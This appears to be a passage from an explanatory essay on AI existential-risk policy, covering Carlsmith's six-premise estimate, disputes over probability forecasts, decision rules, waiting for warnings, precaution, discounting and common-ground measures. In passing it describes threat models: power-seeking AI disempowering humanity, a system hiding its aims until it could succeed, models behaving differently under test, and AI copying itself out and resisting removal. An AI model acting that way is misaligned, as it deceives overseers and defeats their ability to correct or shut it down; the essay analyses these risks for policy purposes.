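Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein explains in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strongest versions of that principle put the burden on whoever creates the potential risk.

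A ban takes something from people who want the technology, but the technology may endanger people who never agreed to it. A reasonable compromise is to ask both developers and governments for the evidence they can best provide, though this doesn't change how likely a catastrophe is. A developer can test its own model far more easily than an outsider can, so it should have to show what it has done to make the model safe. A government should have to justify any restriction, and a ban should need stronger reasons than a reporting rule.

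### Putting a number on the threat

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the risk by breaking the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070. He gave each premise a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that makes plans, understands power and outperforms the best humans at some important tasks (65 per cent).
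2. People have strong incentives to build it (80 per cent).
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive enough to use (40 per cent).
4. Some of the systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65 per cent).
5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power (40 per cent).
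6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95 per cent).

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5 per cent. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. Capable agents are now on sale, so someone might put the first two premises close to 100 per cent, which would roughly double the original figure even if their view of alignment had not changed. Someone who put the third premise at 10 per cent and accepted the rest of his numbers would get 1.3 per cent. People can therefore use the method to find where they disagree.

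Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's steps can also mislead. People are reluctant to call any single step almost certain, so adding steps tends to lower the answer. Ten steps at 90 per cent each come to only 35 per cent. Carlsmith checked for this by regrouping his argument into three premises and again got about 5 per cent, though he admits he was already used to his earlier numbers. Catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises is false, so he treats the product as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. Using low and high figures for each premise, he got results from about 1 to 40 per cent.

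Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, argues that an average leaves out too much when the uncertainty is this wide. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI is about 1.6 per cent, and he thinks the risk is more likely than not below 3 per cent. Even if that is true, someone deciding whether to buy protection today should use the average. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the risk is 0.1 per cent and a 10 per cent chance that it is 30 per cent. The risk is probably tiny, but the average is about 3.1 per cent. The spread matters more if people can find out how large the risk is before they decide.

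### Whether such numbers can guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor think that governments should not use estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They call these estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers" because there are no similar past cases and no tested theory to base them on. An insurer can justify its estimate of a driver's risk with the records of similar drivers. Astronomers can justify theirs for a giant asteroid impact by combining data on thousands of small impacts with a physical theory that links size to frequency.

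Estimates of the risk vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts gave at least 12 per cent, and another quarter gave 0.25 per cent or less.

We could not tell who was right from a forecaster's record on other questions, because overestimating rare events barely worsens a forecaster's score under the usual scoring systems. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never gives a probability below 1 per cent. If the two forecast different events, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the better one would get the better result on one common score. If they forecast the same events, they would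 need far fewer forecasts, but still more than anyone could realistically make.

The main reply is that a decision implies a rough probability even if nobody states it. Carlsmith observes that our actions often express "bets" about the future even without explicit forecasts. A government that refuses to spend £10 million to prevent a possible loss of £1 billion is acting as if the chance of the loss were below 1 per cent, or as if the spending would not work. If the government states its probability, critics can at least challenge it.

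Narayanan and Kapoor also make a forecast when they say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, and no set of similar past cases supports that forecast either. They could drop it and rely on the burden of proof. That would give governments a reason to leave AI alone by default, but no reason to think that doing so is safer.

Narayanan and Kapoor are more convincing about how people misuse the numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the risk at only 15 per cent, which bewildered experts. They conclude that plain words would be better than numbers. But if Khan had said only that the risk was "small", nobody would have noticed how differently she was using the word.

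An uncertain probability can still be good enough for making a decision. A researcher commenting on the blog of the AI critic Gary Marcus suggests starting with the decision and working out what probability would change it. If a measure is worthwhile whenever the probability exceeds 1 per cent, and every credible estimate is above 2 per cent, the exact figure doesn't affect the decision. But experts' estimates of AI risk often lie on both sides of such a threshold, and then the choice of decision rule matters.

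### Comparing the decision rules

The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose preparing for a danger costs $10 and prevents a loss of $1,000 if the danger is real. Doing nothing has an expected loss of $1,000 times the probability that the danger is real, so preparing is better if that probability is more than 1 per cent.

The sceptics in the 2023 debate project gave a median estimate of 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group gave 20 per cent. The expected loss from doing nothing is 1.2 at the sceptics' estimate and 200 at the concerned group's, so preparing is a waste of money at the first and well worth the money at the second. The two groups could therefore give a government opposite advice even if they agreed about every cost.

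Under a worst-case rule, or maximin, one chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is a loss of 10 if one prepares and a loss of 1,000 if one does nothing, so one should prepare. An article in Lawfare recommends this approach for AI, on the grounds that regulators cannot easily measure the risk but know that it might be catastrophic.

Other rules use a range of probabilities. Under the maximality rule, an option is acceptable unless some other option is better at every probability in the range. Preparing is worse at 0.12 per cent and better at 20 per cent, so both options are acceptable. A more cautious rule is to judge each option by its worst expected value across the range.

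| Rule | Preparing | Doing nothing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value at 0.12% | 10 | 1.2 | Do nothing |
| Expected value at 20% | 10 | 200 | Prepare |
| Worst case | 10 | 1,000 | Prepare |
| Maximality, 0.12% to 20% | 10 | 1.2 to 200 | Either |
| Worst expected value in the range | 10 | 200 | Prepare |

The worst-case rule is too insensitive to cost and probability to be a general guide. It would still favour preparing if the cost rose to 900 and the danger had a one in a billion chance of being real. *Lawfare*'s article avoids this by limiting the rule to "nontrivial" risks, but deciding which risks qualify requires at least a rough probability. Maximality allows for people's uncertainty but often leaves them without an answer, and a government still has to pass the budget or reject it.

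The example also assumes that preparing always works. If preparing removed only a tenth of the danger, it would be worth 10 only if the probability were above 10 per cent. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, by the economist Charles Jones (2025), includes the effectiveness of preparing in a model. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's income. Jones also compares AI with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4 per cent of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent.

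Jones's main case assumes a 1 per cent risk of extinction over ten years. It also assumes that spending could remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a whole year's national income would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of income each year on reducing the risk, even if we give no weight to future generations. If the risk is 0.5 per cent, the best share is 8.3 per cent.

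These figures depend heavily on the inputs. If Jones's other assumptions stay the same, the optimal spending in his equation falls to zero once the risk is below about 0.24 per cent, because the first dollar would reduce the risk too little to be worthwhile. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12 per cent could therefore accept the whole model and spend nothing. Nobody has measured how much a given amount of spending reduces the risk. Still, Jones shows that the case for spending a lot doesn't require a high probability of doom or any concern for people born in the distant future.

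### Whether to wait for a warning

People can also wait and prepare only if they get a warning. Let p be the chance that the danger is real. Let q be the chance that, if it is real, a clear warning comes early enough for people to prepare. Waiting costs nothing if there is no danger, 10 if the warning comes in time and 1,000 if it doesn't. The average cost is

p[10q + 1,000(1 − q)]

If p is 5 per cent, waiting is better than preparing now only if q is above about 81 per cent. If p is 20 per cent, q must be above about 96 per cent. If p is 0.12 per cent, waiting is better even if no warning ever comes.

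For AI, q depends on whether less serious failures come first and whether people respond to them. Carlsmith expects a good number of such warnings, and the break-ins of July 2026 could count as one. But a warning is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond. If AI speeds up AI research, the time between a warning and a serious failure might shrink from ten years to one. A system that hid its aims until it could succeed would give no warning.

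Waiting is most valuable when it keeps a choice open. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the irreversible development of wild land. Suppose developing a valley now is worth 110, and leaving it wild will turn out to be worth either 200 or nothing, with equal chances. Leaving it wild is worth 100 on average, so development looks slightly better. But if people can learn the valley's value by waiting ten years, and development would then be worth 100, they can keep the valley wild if that is worth 200 and develop it otherwise, for an average of 150. Economists call the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment "quasi-option value", as defined in the OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis.

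Applied to AI, this reasoning can support either waiting or acting early, depending on the decision. It favors waiting to release a powerful open-weight model, because developers can still release it later but nobody can recall the copies once it is out. It can favor building safeguards early, because it may later be too late to build them. Delay can also cause irreversible harm. If an AI would have found a cure for a cancer, people die during the delay whom the cure could have saved.

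People may also learn more by building a technology than by waiting. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models both kinds of learning. Moving slowly keeps open the option of stopping later if the technology proves too dangerous, but building it reveals things that waiting would not. The paper calls the 2023 public letter asking for a pause on giant AI experiments premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and had taught people a great deal. That judgement dates from June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. It would have been weak even without the attack, because an unlikely disaster usually doesn't happen, so its absence doesn't show that the risk was wise to take.

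The best time to pause depends on how long safety knowledge stays useful. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) presents a model in which knowledge gained early protects people for longer, but some of it goes out of date as AI improves. If knowledge decays continuously at a rate of 10 per cent per unit of progress in capability, about 37 per cent remains after ten units. Stronger models may also make safety research more productive, which favours pausing later. If research is equally productive throughout and nothing goes out of date, it is best to do safety research before advancing capability.

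Economists face a similar choice over climate change. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) explains that waiting can be best if people learn fast and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and a risk of sudden change favour acting early. For realistic climate figures, the risk of irreversible damage usually outweighs the benefit of waiting. This reasoning is hard to apply to AI because researchers are learning fast, but the systems are also changing fast.

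People may need to start work early on a distant threat if preparing for it takes longer than the warning they will get. Suppose the danger is 60 years away, clear signs will appear 10 years before it, and people need 50 years to develop safeguards and agree on how to enforce them. They have to start within 10 years. If they wait for the signs, they will finish 40 years too late, so q in the formula is zero.

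Early work is more likely to keep its value if it doesn't depend on a particular AI design, such as building inspection agencies that several governments trust. Detailed plans for specific machines are harder to justify. A safety researcher in 1960 could not have known that developers would one day train AI on most of the text on the internet, and plans for the machines of 1960 would be useless now.

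### When precaution does harm

Precaution can mean anything from a modest rule to a ban. The declaration that governments adopted in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible environmental damage. *The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein, 2002) calls weak versions like this one sensible but rejects the strong version, under which a regulator must act even without evidence that significant harm is likely. Inaction and regulation both carry risks, so a principle that forbids taking risks would forbid both. A regulator who followed it could neither permit nor ban an AI that might help a terrorist but might also cure a disease.

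Precaution can itself do harm. Carlsmith thinks that cutting back on nuclear power after well-known accidents plausibly did more harm than good. For AI, a strict ban might delay medicines or move research to countries with weaker rules. Enforcing it worldwide might also require a surveillance system that a future dictator could use to stay in power permanently.

Suppose the preparations in the example have a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster that costs 1,000. Their expected cost rises from 10 to 20, so they are now worthwhile only if the danger is more than 2 per cent likely. The worst outcome of preparing now costs 1,010, compared with 1,000 for doing nothing, so doing nothing becomes the better choice under the worst-case rule. This would be true even if the preparations had only a one-in-a-million chance of causing the disaster.

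Sunstein still supports extra precautions against the worst outcomes. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006), he gives three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a truly catastrophic loss. Politicians put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits much later. And regulators sometimes cannot assign probabilities at all. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006), he argues that when harm is also irreversible and poorly understood, regulators should buy an "option" to prevent it later, much as Arrow and Fisher would pay to keep the valley wild.

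His second reason applies well to AI, because a president who slows AI development faces the drawbacks before the next election and may die long before anyone benefits. But none of the three reasons shows how much precaution is enough. A regulator still has to compare the danger from AI with the dangers the precaution creates, and for a worldwide ban both might be catastrophic.

### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

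Deciding by expected value leads to odd choices when a possible loss is enormous. A one in a billion chance of losing a trillion is an expected loss of 1,000, which would justify paying 10 to avoid it. Anyone could then demand money by describing a big enough disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal hell outweighs anything they might give up on earth. They say that some people in AI safety reason this way about extinction, counting all the lives that might ever exist as part of the loss.

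One problem with such arguments is that tiny probabilities can also count against a precaution. If there is a one in a billion chance that a precaution prevents extinction, there may be a similarly small chance that it causes extinction, and nobody can tell which is larger. The calculation then depends on differences far too small to estimate.

This objection is weak against most published estimates, since 5 per cent is not a tiny probability. People insure their houses against much less likely events. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, also think governments should leave the vast future out of the calculation. They object that counting it would justify reducing the risk even if that required extreme sacrifices from people alive now, which a democratic government could not accept. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing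 catastrophes. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that an unsupported 1 per cent estimate should not direct enormous sums either. So the dispute returns to whether the evidence can support even a rough figure.

### Effects that nobody can foresee

A deeper problem is that people cannot foresee most of the effects of their actions. The philosopher Hilary Greaves separates two kinds of ignorance in *Cluelessness* (2016). The first occurs in what she calls simple cases. For example, holding a door open for a stranger may delay her by a few seconds, which could eventually change who is born. Nobody has any reason to expect good effects more than bad ones, so Greaves thinks it is reasonable to treat them as cancelling out.

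In a complex case, people have specific reasons pointing in both directions and no good way to weigh them. Funding alignment research might make AI safer, but it might also make AI more useful to customers and so speed up the race to build it. Those effects don't cancel out just because nobody knows which is larger.

According to Friederich's *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, Greaves responds by looking for actions aimed at the long term from the start. That may not be enough, because alignment research is aimed at the long term and still has this problem. The forum post *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* quotes the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, who doubts that any compelling decision theory takes this uncertainty seriously and still supports the usual priorities of people who want to do the most good. Under maximality, for example, funding alignment research and not funding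 it might both be acceptable.

The effects of doing nothing are as hard to foresee as the effects of acting, so cluelessness is not an argument for doing nothing. It is a better argument for reversible measures. For example, a government that funds a research programme for five years can stop funding it if the programme turns out to speed up the AI race.

### Discounting future harm

Economists usually count a future cost as smaller than the same cost today. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a loss of 1,000 in 50 years counts as about 228 today, so spending 10 to prevent it is worthwhile only if the loss is more than 4.4 per cent likely. If the loss is a century away, the threshold is about 19 per cent. Beyond about 156 years, spending 10 would not be worthwhile even if the loss were certain. At a discount rate of 0.2 per cent, the threshold for a loss a century away is only about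 1.2 per cent.

There are good reasons to discount money. People will probably be richer in future, so a pound will matter less to them, and money invested today will grow. It is much harder to justify treating a child's death in 2126 as less bad than one today merely because it comes later. A government could discount money at 3 per cent and the value of lives at close to zero.

A low discount rate can make a very small risk important. *The Economics of p(doom)* includes a case in which the extinction risk grows with the economy but can never exceed 0.000001. The model's planner would still give up a substantial share of consumption to remove the risk, particularly if the planner is patient and growth is fast. But discounting matters much less if the danger is close. For a loss 20 years away, a 3 per cent rate raises the threshold only from 1 to 1.8 per cent. Someone who expects dangerous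 AI in the 2040s therefore can't dismiss it by discounting, though an ordinary commercial rate would justify ignoring a danger expected in the 2400s.

### Measures that both sides could accept

Some measures are worth taking across much of the range of estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor looked for such measures in November 2025 with three people who helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and rapidly becomes superintelligent. The two groups disagree about how far AI will go and how soon, but their Asterisk article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, lists several policies they both support.

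They want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to examine systems during and after training, and stronger protection for employees who report dangers. These measures mainly raise q, the chance of a timely warning. Suppose they raised it from 50 to 95 per cent. In the earlier example, that improvement would be worth about 22 to someone who was waiting and thought the danger 5 per cent likely. It would be worth only about 0.5 to someone who thought the danger 0.12 per cent likely, so a sceptic should support auditing if it is cheap. Someone who thought the danger 20 per cent likely would rather prepare at once, but if a government refused to do so, auditing would be worth about 89. This assumes that auditors can recognise a dangerous system, even one that behaves differently during a test, and that somebody will act on what they find.

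Both groups also want governments to employ people who understand AI well enough to follow its progress. Sceptics can support this because the same staff would help with fraud, hacking and other ordinary problems. The proposal assumes that governments can hire these people despite competition from AI companies, and keep them independent of those companies.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with *AI 2027* that today's AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons and data centres, and that people should treat every AI as possibly misaligned. Keeping an AI away from such systems protects people only if the AI cannot break into them. It also requires competitors to show the same restraint, because a country might give an AI control of its weapons if it feared that a rival's AI would react faster. Narayanan and Kapoor expect these controls to remain useful. *AI 2027*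 predicts that they will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so it puts much more weight on solving alignment.

Both groups support alignment research, on the assumption that researchers can make progress in time and that their results will improve safety at least as much as they speed up the race. They also think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, partly because defenders can use it against attacks. This assumes that hospitals and power companies will adopt AI soon enough to keep up with attackers, and that the systems they adopt are not themselves a threat.

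The agreement does not extend to restricting AI development now. Supporters of a restriction need to believe that the danger is fairly likely or close, that a restriction would reduce it, and that enforcing it would not create an equally bad danger. Narayanan and Kapoor reject at least the second of these beliefs. The two sides could still agree in advance on what evidence would justify a halt, such as independent testers finding that a model can copy itself to outside computers and resist removal. Sceptics who expect that never to happen would give up little by agreeing, and people who are worried would get a faster response if it did happen, provided the evidence appeared while people could still stop the system.
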